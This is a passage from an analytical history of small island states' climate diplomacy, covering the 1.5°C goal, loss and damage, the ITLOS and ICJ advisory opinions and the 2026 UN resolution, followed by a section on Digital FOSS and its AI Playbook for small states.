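Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, spent months bringing together ministers from rich and poor countries at small private meetings. These meetings grew into the High Ambition Coalition. In *The High Ambition Coalition*, Yamin, who advised the Marshall Islands, traces the idea to the failure at Copenhagen. On 6 December 2015, midway through the Paris conference, ministers and envoys from the Marshall Islands, Tuvalu, St Lucia, Grenada, Norway, Mexico, Colombia, Angola, the EU and the United States met at a restaurant. They agreed that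 the talks were heading for a weak deal.

People disagree about whose idea the High Ambition Coalition was. According to Climate Home News, the EU's climate commissioner, Miguel Arias Cañete, called it a "masterplan" from Brussels, while others credited de Brum. The coalition names the Marshall Islands as its founder. Both accounts could be partly right. The EU had its own good reasons to want such a group, but de Brum was probably better placed to convene it, because a European invitation to press China and India would have looked like the usual quarrel between rich and poor countries.

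*What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?* lists four positions that de Brum set out for coalition members to share: strong recognition of 1.5°C, a clear path to a low-carbon future, updates to national pledges every five years, and support for developing countries, including the promised $100 billion a year. The coalition did not negotiate as a bloc, so a government could join without giving up its own positions on other issues.

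Each side got something from this. The islands wanted the temperature limit and the money. The EU wanted to press the big emitters, as Arias Cañete, the EU Climate Commissioner, said openly soon after the conference. The United States had long objected to treaties that required nothing of developing countries, and regular updates would apply to China and India too. The World Economic Forum's *How the world got a climate deal* (2015) adds that references to 1.5°C brought several influential developing countries over to the American side.

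The islands had changed their position to make this possible. In the 1990s they had asked for cuts from industrial countries alone. In Durban in 2011, governments decided that the Paris talks should produce an agreement "applicable to all Parties", and most AOSIS members submitted pledges to limit their own emissions. The pledges were a small burden because the islands emitted so little, but they removed the disagreement that had divided the islands from the United States at Kyoto.

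The coalition soon claimed to speak for more than 100 countries, including 79 from Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific, as well as the EU and the United States. Canada, Brazil and Australia joined before the conference ended, but China and India stayed out. Most of the world's governments supported 1.5°C by then, so the coalition's main contribution was to bring in large emitters and donors. AOSIS members together produced less than 1% of the world's emissions and had little to offer in return for concessions.

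The United States was still reluctant to accept 1.5°C as a firm goal. Saleemul Huq, who advised the vulnerable countries, said that President Obama at first asked them to drop the demand because it would be too difficult to meet. In PBS's *Aspirational Climate Goal Embraced at U.N. Talks, But Not by U.S* (2018), Huq recalled that they refused and threatened to walk out. This is a participant's account, but the threat makes sense, because an agreement rejected by the countries most at risk would have embarrassed France, the host, and the consensus rule gave their objection some force.

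Two days before the conference was due to finish, the draft still contained three options: a firm limit of 2°C, a limit of 2°C with an aspiration to reach 1.5°C, and a limit of 1.5°C. Governments chose something close to the second. Article 2 of the Paris Agreement sets the goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, the figure the islands had wanted.

Small island states had less influence over when the treaty took effect. Like the Kyoto Protocol, it needed 55 ratifications and a 55% share of emissions, but the share was now measured against global emissions. Fiji ratified first, and the Marshall Islands, Palau and the Maldives soon followed. Their ratifications counted toward the 55, but nearly all of the required emissions share had to come from larger states. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016.

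### The price of an article on loss and damage

"Loss and damage" is the negotiators' term for harm from climate change in developing countries. The islands had sought compensation for it since the early 1990s, and in Paris they insisted on an article about it, separate from the one on adaptation. Rich countries feared that the article would help victims claim money from them. According to Democracy Now!'s *Loss and Damage* (2015), the Indian journalist Nitin Sethi obtained documents from the talks and reported that the United States was pressing vulnerable countries to give up any right to compensation.

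The islands and the poorest countries would not accept an agreement without a separate provision on loss and damage, and the United States in particular would not accept a route to liability (Burkett, 2016, *Reading Between the Red Lines*). The compromise largely satisfied both sides. Article 8 of the agreement covers loss and damage separately, and paragraph 51 of the decision that adopted the agreement states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation".

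The islands also got a task force on people displaced by climate change and a clearing house for information on insurance, but no clear source of money. Ourbak and Magnan, one of whom worked for the French presidency of the conference, still count the separate article on loss and damage as a clear success. It made the issue a permanent subject of the negotiations, which the islands had wanted for more than twenty years. But countries that expected to be asked for compensation had ensured that the article gave no one a claim against them.

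The exclusion may also have helped the islands to get 1.5°C. Both issues were open in the last 48 hours, and American negotiators could give way more easily on a temperature they regarded as an aspiration than on possible liability. But the exclusion was more directly traded for the article on loss and damage, Article 8, whose effect it limits. Its wording covers only that article, so it does not settle what countries may owe under other international law.

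### The IPCC report of 2018

The Paris decision also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how emissions would have to fall to stay within that limit. The invitation was perhaps the islands' most useful gain after the limit itself, because the lack of research had been the weakest part of their case in the expert review.

In response to the invitation, governments and observer organisations nominated 541 experts, and the IPCC chose 74 lead authors, who drew on more than 6,000 studies. They found that 2°C of warming would raise sea levels about 10 centimetres more than 1.5°C would, and would destroy nearly all coral reefs. They also found that staying within 1.5°C was still possible but would require drastic cuts in fossil fuel use within about a decade.

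Governments had to approve the summary line by line in South Korea in October 2018. Saudi Arabia's delegates, sometimes with American support, tried to shorten the passages on consequences and say more about the limits of the research. According to Third World Network, delegates also argued at length over gaps in knowledge, fairness between countries, and past emissions. The United States, which by then intended to leave the Paris Agreement under President Trump, said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

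Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia wanted only to "note" it, and the United States was willing to note it and thank its authors. Delegates debated for two and a half hours without reaching agreement. The dispute continued until June 2019, when delegates praised the report as "the best available science" but ended formal discussion of its findings, which dismayed island delegates (Euronews, 2019).

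The objectors had again kept the official response weak, but they had much less control over how people outside the talks used the report. The IPCC's head of communications told PBS that news organisations worldwide published 10,000 articles about it within 24 hours. He exaggerated when he added that nobody talked about 2°C any more, but 1.5°C had become a standard against which campaigners, companies and governments measured climate plans.

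### What a single threshold can achieve

The 1.5°C limit suited AOSIS because no member had to give up much for it, whereas payments for forests would have benefited some members more than others. It was also easy for outsiders to support. An African government could back the limit without accepting the rest of the islands' programme, and several European governments backed it while opposing the islands on compensation.

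Scientists can also translate a temperature limit into a limit on total emissions, because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. To stop warming at any level, the world must reach net zero, when it removes as much carbon dioxide as it emits. A stricter limit requires reaching it sooner. Climate Analytics put the date for zero greenhouse gas emissions at 2060–2080 for 1.5°C and 2080–2100 for 2°C. The Paris Agreement aims for the second half of the century, and the adviser to St Lucia doubts that governments would have accepted any such date without a temperature goal to justify it.

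According to the Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service, the Paris Agreement does not formally define how to tell when the world has passed 1.5°C. Warming exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, but the limit refers to warming over 20 to 30 years (Climate Analytics, 2025). Temperature is also an imperfect measure of the islands' main worry, sea-level rise, which depends partly on how early emissions fall.

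The larger weakness is that a global limit does not specify what any one country must do. The AOSIS draft of 1994 would have set a binding target for each industrial country, but under the Paris Agreement governments choose their own pledges. At the end of 2015 these pledges implied about 3°C of warming, twice the islands' limit. The Harvard economist Robert Stavins complained in Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* of "too much talk about goals" and wanted negotiators to focus on strengthening the pledges.

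Stavins was right that the pledges mattered more for emissions, but the islands could not make large emitters such as China or the United States pledge more. A shared limit at least let anyone show that the pledges were too small. It was also much easier for large emitters to accept than a target of their own, which is probably one reason the islands got it.

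## Courts, funds and the record of results, 2013–2026

The Paris Agreement gave the islands a temperature limit that bound no particular country and an article on loss and damage that provided no money. Over the following decade, island governments worked on both problems by pressing for a fund in the climate talks and asking international courts what legal obligations large emitters already had.

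### Thirty-one years to a fund

The islands had wanted money from the start. In December 1991, while governments were still drafting the climate convention, Vanuatu submitted AOSIS's *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991). Under this proposal, industrial countries would make compulsory contributions to an insurance pool covering damage from rising seas in the most at-risk developing countries, both small islands and those with low-lying coasts.

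Under the plan, industrial countries would not have had to contribute for at least ten years, according to a chapter on the United Nations University website. By then, scientists hoped to know more about how fast the sea would rise. Islands could not have claimed until the sea had risen by an agreed amount and at an agreed speed, so a government that doubted the science could have signed up expecting never to pay.

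Industrial countries immediately rejected the proposal for compulsory payments for damage. Robert Van Lierop, the first AOSIS chair, had been a civil rights lawyer in the United States. In an interview with Gabbatiss (2023), *The Carbon Brief Interview*, he traced the proposal partly to that work, in which he had looked for goals that would change the balance of power in a negotiation. That aim may be why the proposal failed, since compulsory payments look a lot like an admission of responsibility, and rich countries seem to have worried about that more than about the amount of money.

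In October 2012, AOSIS again asked for a mechanism that would provide insurance against extreme weather, compensation for damage from gradual changes such as sea-level rise, and help with managing risk (AOSIS 2012). A year later, in Warsaw, governments created the Warsaw International Mechanism for Loss and Damage. It was meant to gather knowledge, coordinate other organisations and encourage support, but it had no fund and no power to compensate anyone.

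Governments agreed to set up a fund in November 2022, at the climate conference in Egypt. By then the demand no longer came mainly from islands. Pakistan, which had just suffered catastrophic floods, was chairing the G77, and the whole group backed the fund. The islands deserve credit for pushing the idea for 31 years, but they got the fund only when the much larger G77 wanted it too.

The fund also lacks the features that made the 1991 pool objectionable. Contributions are voluntary, and the money is officially "complementary and additional support" rather than compensation.

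The loss and damage fund has received little money. By late 2025 governments had pledged a little under $800 million and paid in about half. On 22 October 2026 the fund held its first emergency meeting and agreed to set aside around $20 million for Nepal after floods there. Fill The Fund's *FRLD Responds to Nepal Floods* (2026), a campaign group's press release, puts Nepal's recovery needs at $4.71 billion, so the money would cover about 0.4% of them. The campaign wants bigger contributions and has a reason to stress the gap, but even if its estimate were several times too high, the money would cover only a small share of the needs. At the end of November, SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) described pledges as scarce and disaster-hit countries as still waiting.

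The countries that would have to pay into a fund lost little by delaying it, and the islands had nothing they could withhold to put pressure on them. Agreement did not end the problem, because a government that dislikes a fund can agree to it and then give very little, whereas it has to keep arguing against a temperature limit it dislikes.

### Two islands and a tribunal

On 31 October 2021, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu created an international organisation, the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. *Request for an Advisory Opinion*, a scholarly note on the case, explains that they did so mainly to seek an advisory opinion, which is a court's non-binding statement of what the law requires. The commission would put its question to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg that interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the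 Sea.

A single state cannot ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion, but a body that states have set up under a suitable treaty can. Two very small countries could therefore create such a body and request an opinion through it, without having to win a vote. This use of procedure was at least as clever as the islands' early draft protocol of 1994.

The commission sent its question in December 2022, and the tribunal answered on 21 May 2024, according to *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, a review from the American Society of International Law. The judges unanimously treated greenhouse gas emissions as a form of marine pollution, which the convention's 169 parties must work to prevent, reduce and control. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that complying with the Paris Agreement may not be enough to meet this duty. Large emitters had often argued that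 the climate treaties contain all their obligations on climate change.

The opinion was much less helpful on what a given country has to do. According to the scholarly note, it raises more questions than it answers about what the duties require and how a court could check compliance. The United States, the largest historical emitter, has never joined the convention, so the opinion does not cover it.

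### The students' question

In 2019 a group of law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu began campaigning for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. They lobbied their own governments first and then governments outside the region, according to Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026). Vanuatu took up the cause and led a coalition of island countries.

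States cannot request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice themselves, so Vanuatu needed the General Assembly to do it. Palau had sought a similar request in 2011 but gave up. In March 2023, the Assembly adopted Vanuatu's request by consensus. It probably helped that the resolution only asked a question. Nobody had to accept the answer in advance, and governments that expected to dislike it could still argue their case before the judges, as many did. IISD's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) describes record participation by states and international organisations.

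The Assembly asked what states must do to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences they face if they cause significant harm, particularly to small island developing states. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains the full text.

### The duty to prevent significant harm

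The judges drew on both the climate treaties and customary international law, which consists of general practices that states accept as legally binding. Customary law binds even countries that have not joined a treaty or have left one. This mattered in July 2025 because the United States was again leaving the Paris Agreement.

The most important customary rule in the opinion is the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment of other states. It goes back to a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged property in the United States. In 1941 arbitrators ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury from fumes in another country. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held more broadly that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. By 1996 the court had recognised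 a general duty to respect the environment of other states and of areas that no state controls.

A state does not break this duty merely because harm occurs. It has to act with due diligence, which means taking the measures reasonably available to it. The judges included the following:

- making suitable rules and enforcing them
- taking account of scientific and technical information
- assessing risks in advance
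- notifying and consulting other states where appropriate
- taking precautions where the science is uncertain

The standard of care is higher for more capable states, and it rises with the probability and severity of harm. For climate change, the court called the standard "stringent", partly because the IPCC's work had established the risk beyond dispute.

The court found that the duty can apply when many states' activities cause harm together, even if each activity is insignificant alone and each state's share is hard to determine. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, such as fumes from a smelter, and not a global process with countless causes.

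Governments also argued that they were not responsible for what private companies emit. The judges held that a state must regulate companies under its jurisdiction and is responsible for its own failure to do so, which meant they did not have to treat a company's emissions as the state's own act. Licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels could also be part of a state's failure to protect the climate. The reasoning about regulating companies would matter in any advisory opinion on AI, since companies build the models.

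The opinion also strengthened the weakest part of the Paris Agreement, the national pledges. The court found that each pledge must represent the country's highest possible ambition, and that all the pledges together must be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C, which the judges treated as the agreement's primary temperature goal. The islands had never won such a strong statement in negotiations.

### Causation and reparation

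Under the court's reasoning, a state can be legally responsible for breaking its climate duties even if nobody has proved that it caused any damage. Because those duties protect a common interest, even a country that has suffered no injury can demand that the state stop the breach and comply, though the uninjured country can't claim money for itself.

A country seeking reparation must also show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between another state's wrongful act and its own loss. Some governments told the court that this would be impossible for climate change, while others wanted the judges to presume causation. The court accepted neither position and divided the question of causation into two steps.

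A claimant first has to link an event or trend, such as a drought, to human-caused climate change, which scientists can often do. The claimant then has to show how far a particular state, or group of states, is responsible for the damage. This is harder, and courts would have to decide it case by case. The judges acknowledged that the link is weaker than for local pollution, but noted that researchers can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions. An injured country could sue one large emitter without suing the others.

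If a claim against an emitter succeeded, the emitter might have to rebuild damaged infrastructure, restore ecosystems or pay compensation. In exceptional cases, a court could award a lump sum where the exact loss is uncertain.

The court narrowly interpreted the exclusion of liability that rich countries had obtained in Paris. It found that the climate treaties did not displace the ordinary law of state responsibility, and cited in support declarations that several states had made on joining the treaties. As a precaution, Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu had made such declarations when they joined the climate convention in the 1990s, and these helped them about thirty years later.

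Even so, the opinion does not by itself secure a payment. The judges did not name any state as responsible or put a figure on any loss, and they held that small island states have the same remedies as any other injured state. A lawsuit also needs a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented, and neither the United States nor China has accepted its jurisdiction over disputes in general.

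The court also made a finding of more immediate use to the islands, that countries need not update the coordinates of their maritime zones as the sea advances. An island that loses coastline can therefore keep its claim to the surrounding waters. Tuvalu later welcomed this finding and the court's support for the continued statehood of countries that lose land, neither of which placed much of a burden on large emitters.

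### The General Assembly votes

Vanuatu wanted the Assembly to act on the opinion. An early draft resolution sought full compensation, according to PINA's *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The draft also included an "International Register of Damage" to record evidence and claims. To win more support, the sponsors dropped the register after nearly a dozen rounds of consultation, and the Trump administration urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the whole resolution (Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*).

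Vanuatu went ahead with the resolution, which passed on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Amendments backed by Saudi Arabia and others failed.

In the resolution, the Assembly called on states to comply with the obligations the court had identified. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* adds that the Secretary-General is to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and that the subject returns to the agenda in 2028. The islands got something similar in Cancún in 2010, when a review gave them an official reason to keep bringing up the 1.5°C limit.

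Vanuatu's second resolution did not have the consensus that its first had three years earlier. The American delegate objected that the sponsors were treating a non-binding opinion as binding, and that this would interfere with each country's right to manage its own energy policy. Saudi Arabia wanted climate obligations to stay within the climate treaties.

Some countries with more sympathy for the islands also had doubts. In UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), an automatic record of a later meeting, Ethiopia's delegate said his country had abstained because the opinion paid too little attention to poverty and access to energy. Türkiye, which was about to host the next climate conference, also abstained. Suriname co-sponsored the resolution as a member of AOSIS but told the Assembly that it would keep developing its oil and gas.

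The vote was a clear diplomatic success, since a country of about 300,000 people got a text adopted that the United States had worked to stop. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) notes that the vote had no immediate practical effect. The Italian magazine also reports that national courts have already begun to cite the opinion, including in a ruling that the Dutch government had not done enough to protect people on the Caribbean island of Bonaire.

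National courts are probably the most promising way for the opinion to change what governments do, because governments usually obey their own judges. But this works best in countries that already take climate law seriously. The Dutch Supreme Court ordered deeper emission cuts in 2019, long before the opinion, so the Bonaire case might have ended the same way without it.

### Emissions, warming and money

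Global emissions have risen for most of the time that AOSIS has campaigned to cut them. The IPCC put greenhouse gas emissions in 2019 at 54% above their 1990 level. Most of the growth came from China and other developing countries, which the islands' 1994 draft would have exempted from targets. Even complete success at Kyoto would therefore have left much of the later growth unaddressed.

The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century, and 2025 was only slightly cooler. Little room remains under the long-term limit. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming of 2.8°C this century under existing policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if governments carried out all their pledges. The pledges made in 2015 implied about 3°C.

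Rich countries have also been late with money. In Copenhagen they promised developing countries $100 billion a year by 2020, and by the OECD's count they first reached that level in 2022. At the 2024 conference in Baku, AOSIS asked for at least $39 billion a year for small island developing states. Its delegates and those of the poorest countries walked out of a meeting to protest the draft deal. Governments settled on a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 for all developing countries, with no guaranteed share for islands.

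AOSIS was less critical of the next conference, held in Belém in 2025. The group's chair, Ilana Seid of Palau, said that leaving without a decision would have been worse than accepting a weak one. A year later, in Antalya, governments failed to agree on a main decision.

Vanuatu argued during the Antalya conference that the court's opinion must guide the talks (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026). The talks ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the European Union, which threatened to leave unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which tends to side with developing countries against rich ones. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, describes a wider dispute that also involved climate finance and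 fairness.

Delegates adopted some narrower decisions, including on adaptation and finance, but they could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions or on how the climate talks should make decisions. Six months earlier, the General Assembly had voted for a text that endorsed the transition away from fossil fuels (The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations*). The talks in Antalya, however, required consensus, so a minority could block agreement.

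### Did the islands change policy?

Van Lierop, the alliance's founding chair, said in 2023 that its biggest achievement had been "to be seen and be heard" and to be a nuisance to developed countries. He added that agreements such as the one in Paris would have been much worse without AOSIS.

There is a good case that the islands did more than this, and some of the best evidence comes from Britain. The IPCC would probably not have written its 2018 report on 1.5°C if the islands had not got that goal into the Paris Agreement. In October 2018, a week after the report was published, British ministers asked their official climate advisers whether to tighten the national target. The following June, Parliament replaced the existing target, an 80% cut by 2050, with net zero. Britain might have tightened its target eventually, but the islands' demand very plausibly affected when it did so and by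 how much.

However, Britain was already willing to cut emissions. It is much harder to find a large emitter that disliked a policy and adopted it because of the islands. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but much of that is due to cheaper solar power and batteries, and island diplomacy had little to do with their price. AOSIS won more than words, but it changed the course of climate policy mainly in countries that were already prepared to act. It gave them a stricter standard and a reason to do so sooner.

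The islands' gains also came at very different speeds.

| Gain | Islands first sought it | Year obtained | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission targets for industrial countries | 1991 | 1997 | 6 |
| 1.5°C in a treaty | 2009 | 2015 | 6 |
| Permanent body on loss and damage | 1991 | 2013 | 22 |
| Loss and damage fund | 1991 | 2022 | 31 |
| Law of the sea opinion | 2021 | 2024 | 3 |
| International Court of Justice opinion | 2011 (Palau) | 2025 | 14 |

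The years mark when governments or judges agreed to something, often less than the islands had asked for. The Kyoto Protocol took another eight years to enter into force, and the fund was still short of money four years after governments created it. The law of the sea opinion came fastest because two islands could start the process themselves. Compensation needed the consent of the countries that would pay, so it took longest, and emissions kept adding to the damage while the islands waited.

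## Digital FOSS and the AI Playbook, 2022–2024

The island states created AOSIS to bargain with larger countries, but small states began cooperating on digital technology, including AI, mainly to learn from one another.

Lew Chuen Hong, IMDA's chief executive, launched Digital FOSS at a reception in Geneva on 24 October 2022, as part of the 30th anniversary of the Forum of Small States (FOSS). OpenAI released ChatGPT five weeks later, so the new group was not a reaction to the AI boom. In his speech, *Transcript of Remarks by CE/IMDA Mr Lew Chuen Hong* (2022), Lew mentioned AI only once, when he said that small countries struggle to gather enough data for it.

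He was more worried that small countries would fall behind in digital technology generally. They lack big home markets in which to scale up inventions and have less money for research. They also struggle to be heard when others are writing the rules, partly because the debates are so technical.

Lew gave Digital FOSS three aims, which he called "enable", "include" and "architect". Members would build their skills through workshops and study visits, join the discussions that shape digital rules, and eventually help write those rules. He singled out the negotiation over the Global Digital Compact, a planned UN agreement on digital technology. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at DPGA Third Annual Members Meeting* that Singapore had started the group to amplify smaller states' voices.

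Most of what Digital FOSS has done since then serves the first aim. In 2023 Singapore started two one-week programmes, a fellowship for senior officials and UN ambassadors and an executive programme for mid-level officials. They cover subjects such as cross-border data flows, and participants compare how their governments handle them. According to IMDA, more than 25 countries had taken part by September 2024, which is roughly a quarter of FOSS. The programmes run every year, Teo said in *Minister Josephine Teo's comments on the Unlocking Potential*. They are separate from the older FOSS fellowship that brings ambassadors to Singapore.

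IMDA also runs courses with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. eTrade for all's *Empowering Small States* (2024) advertised a course that November for up to 25 officials at director level and above. The course was free and lasted 30 hours, according to ITU Academy's *Empowering small states*. ITU Academy lists another course for senior FOSS officials, based on Singapore's policies. A few dozen officials a year is not many for 108 countries, but in a small government one director may be responsible for most of the AI policy.

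### How the Playbook was made

Members of Digital FOSS told Singapore that they wanted a collection of good practices on AI. IMDA asked all of them what obstacles they faced and what help they needed. These consultations began at the start of 2024, according to The Edge Singapore, a business magazine.

On 30 May 2024, Teo chaired a meeting of Digital FOSS ministers and officials during a technology conference in Singapore. Eighteen member states attended, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. At the meeting, Singapore and Rwanda announced that they would lead the work. Rwanda's government wants the country to become a centre for AI in Africa. Its technology minister, Paula Ingabire, said AI could unlock enormous economic opportunities, and also spoke of minimising its risks.

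The two governments first called the project an "AI Governance Playbook". Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Digital Forum* (2024) describes it as a guide to the secure design, development, evaluation and use of AI systems. The governments dropped "governance" from the title before the playbook came out. The new title fits the contents better, since much of the playbook is about how to adopt AI, though they may only have wanted a shorter name.

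Teo announced the finished Playbook on 22 September 2024 at the UN's Summit of the Future in New York (Human Resources Online's *Singapore and Rwanda launch first AI playbook for small states*). World leaders were there to adopt the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact.

The news site allAfrica reported that all 108 members had contributed, probably confusing the members Singapore asked with those that answered. The acknowledgements list 24 countries, along with ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP), as having given feedback, contributions and support. Including Singapore and Rwanda, only 26 members are on record as having taken part, just under a quarter, though others may have sent something without being thanked.

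Six of the 24 countries belong to AOSIS: Fiji, Mauritius, Papua New Guinea, Suriname, Timor-Leste, and Trinidad and Tobago. Singapore is also a member. The list does not include the Maldives, Vanuatu, Tuvalu or the Marshall Islands, which did much of the islands' work on climate. Perhaps they had no staff to spare, or AI seemed less urgent to them than rising seas.

Island states are even scarcer in the body of the book. It has 14 national examples from ten countries, six of them European. The only AOSIS members among the ten are Singapore, which supplied three examples, and Mauritius, which described using drones and AI in its sugar cane fields.

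### What the Playbook recommends

IMDA sorted the members' answers into four shared constraints:

- too little money and other resources
- home markets too small for economies of scale or for a significant voice in AI development
- poor access to data
- a shortage of experts

The first chapter covers skills, computing power and data. Estonia, for example, trains 10% of its public employees each year. By 2030, it wants 80% of its people to have basic AI and data skills and every part of its public sector to use AI. The AI Playbook suggests that governments build their own data centres for sensitive work such as national security and rent computing power from cloud companies for the rest. It also describes a Swiss-led network that shares supercomputers with researchers in other countries.

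The second chapter covers the use of AI in business and government. It advises small states to start with the industries that matter most to them, because they lack the resources to do everything. Rwanda has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, so it started with health. When a patient phones for help, a chatbot suggests questions for the nurse to ask and uses the answers to pick out urgent cases. The Rwandan team based its rules for the service on a World Economic Forum framework instead of writing its own.

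In the third chapter, on trust, Singapore presents two free testing kits. AI Verify is for older kinds of AI, and Project Moonshot is for generative models, which produce text or images. Moonshot combines standard tests with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A small company or ministry can use it to check a product before release without paying for its own test. The AI Playbook also suggests that governments start with existing laws, such as those on privacy, before writing new ones for AI.

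The last chapter, on working with other countries, has the book's only national example of a small state helping to write international rules. Slovakia presided when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and led a working group that updated them in 2024. Slovakia credits the principles with influencing the G20's AI principles, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

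Slovakia's account of its own success is plausible, since the chair of a negotiation can do a lot to shape the compromise. But Slovakia worked through the OECD, which has no AOSIS members, and the principles are not binding. The example is good evidence that a small state can help to change a text, but much weaker evidence that small states can do so as a group or that any AI company acted differently as a result.

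The AI Playbook's preface proposes that members "amplify our collective voice in the international arena", and the last chapter returns to the idea, but the Playbook does not specify what members should jointly ask for. AOSIS had submitted an outline for an entire climate treaty within about seven months of its founding. When the Playbook came out, Digital FOSS was nearly two years old and had not published a common position on what any AI treaty or law should contain.

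### The risks it leaves out

The Playbook divides the risks of AI into two groups. Some come from the model itself, such as bias, toxic language and hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. Others come from how people use it, such as misinformation and cyber-attacks. Elsewhere, the Playbook discusses leaks of personal data, scams, the energy and water that data centres consume, and the danger that poorer people and countries will be left behind.

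The AI Playbook never discusses catastrophic AI risks, such as people losing control of an AI system or a system helping someone to kill on a large scale. The closest it comes is in one of Singapore's examples, a national framework for generative AI that covers nine policy areas. One of these is research on safety and alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The Playbook lists this research without explaining it or suggesting that other small states should support it.

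The book also makes no demands of the companies that develop frontier AI, or of their main host countries, the United States and China. Singapore's framework covers outside testing of models and the reporting of incidents after release, but as domestic policy areas for a government to consider. Large technology firms appear mostly as partners who might help small businesses try out AI or build more efficient data centres.

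The governments of Singapore and Rwanda must have known about the larger risks. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement from the first international summit on AI safety, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Two months earlier, Singapore's foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that AI in weapons could leave humans out of the decision to fire. According to the UN summary of his speech, he wanted all countries to discuss this at the UN. He brought up Digital FOSS separately, as a way for small states to learn from each other about digital technology.

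So Singapore seems to have regarded severe risks as a matter for the whole UN and Digital FOSS as a place for practical help. This division of labour is reasonable, but it meant that small states had no meeting of their own to work out a position on those risks.

The omission also reflects what members asked for. When IMDA consulted them, they wanted advice on adopting AI, on governing it safely and on its effects on society. Governments' comments in the opening pages are nearly all about opportunity. Fiji's ambassador called AI crucial for small states, and Papua New Guinea planned to try it first in land management. These governments might well have seen a section on losing control of AI as remote from their problems in 2024.

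### Does capacity have to come first?

Teo gave the best defence of this approach when she announced the project at the May meeting, saying that by building each other's capacity, small states could "become a credible force in digital governance". Few governments will listen to a delegation that doesn't understand the technology, and such a delegation can't tell whether a proposed compromise is any good.

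An official who has used Moonshot to test a chatbot will be harder to mislead about what safety tests can show. Regular meetings also let officials get to know each other before they need each other's support. And small states can benefit from a better clinic or farm without the agreement of the United States or China, which they would need for most of what they might ask for on frontier AI.

The climate precedent suggests, though, that small states need not build capacity before they negotiate. The island states entered the early climate talks with tiny delegations and a lot of outside help, and they learned a good deal by negotiating. If they had waited until each member had its own climate experts, they would have missed the 1992 convention and probably Kyoto as well.

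Learning to run a chatbot in a clinic doesn't prepare an official to judge whether a developer has tested a new model well enough, or to draft a treaty clause that would let outsiders check the testing. Digital FOSS could teach those skills, but the programmes Singapore has described are mainly about domestic digital policy.

Adopting AI may also change what small states want. Once Estonia's whole public sector depends on AI, its government would have more to lose from a quarrel with its AI suppliers, but those companies would also want to keep it as a customer.

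RSIS rates the Playbook more highly, citing it as a case of small states shaping global norms. That seems overstated, since the book consists mostly of small states advising one another. It may have spread some practices among its readers, such as testing AI before using it in public services, but there is little sign that it affected the rules for frontier model developers.

### The UN talks of 2024

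The Global Digital Compact was the first big chance for Digital FOSS to speak as a group. It had backed the idea from the start, and IMDA's *Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS)* still lists support for the Compact among the group's purposes. At the May 2024 meeting, while negotiations were under way in New York, participants agreed that the Compact should address the circumstances small states share.

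The ministers' request to have their countries' circumstances addressed was so general that almost any paragraph about poorer countries would satisfy it, and it gave negotiators no wording to defend. AOSIS, by contrast, had gone into the climate talks with a number and a date, which other governments had to accept, reject or amend. The meeting was closed to the public, so ministers may have been more specific in private, but the chair's public summary contains no proposed text.

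At a FOSS reception four days after the Playbook's launch, Singapore's foreign minister said that FOSS had played "a pivotal role" in the adoption of the Pact for the Future (*Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2024). He was thanking his guests, so some of this may be politeness. The FOSS members that negotiated jointly over the Pact did so through the separate Small States Group. That group's search for middle ground may well have helped to save the Pact, but this is different from getting larger countries to accept something they had opposed.

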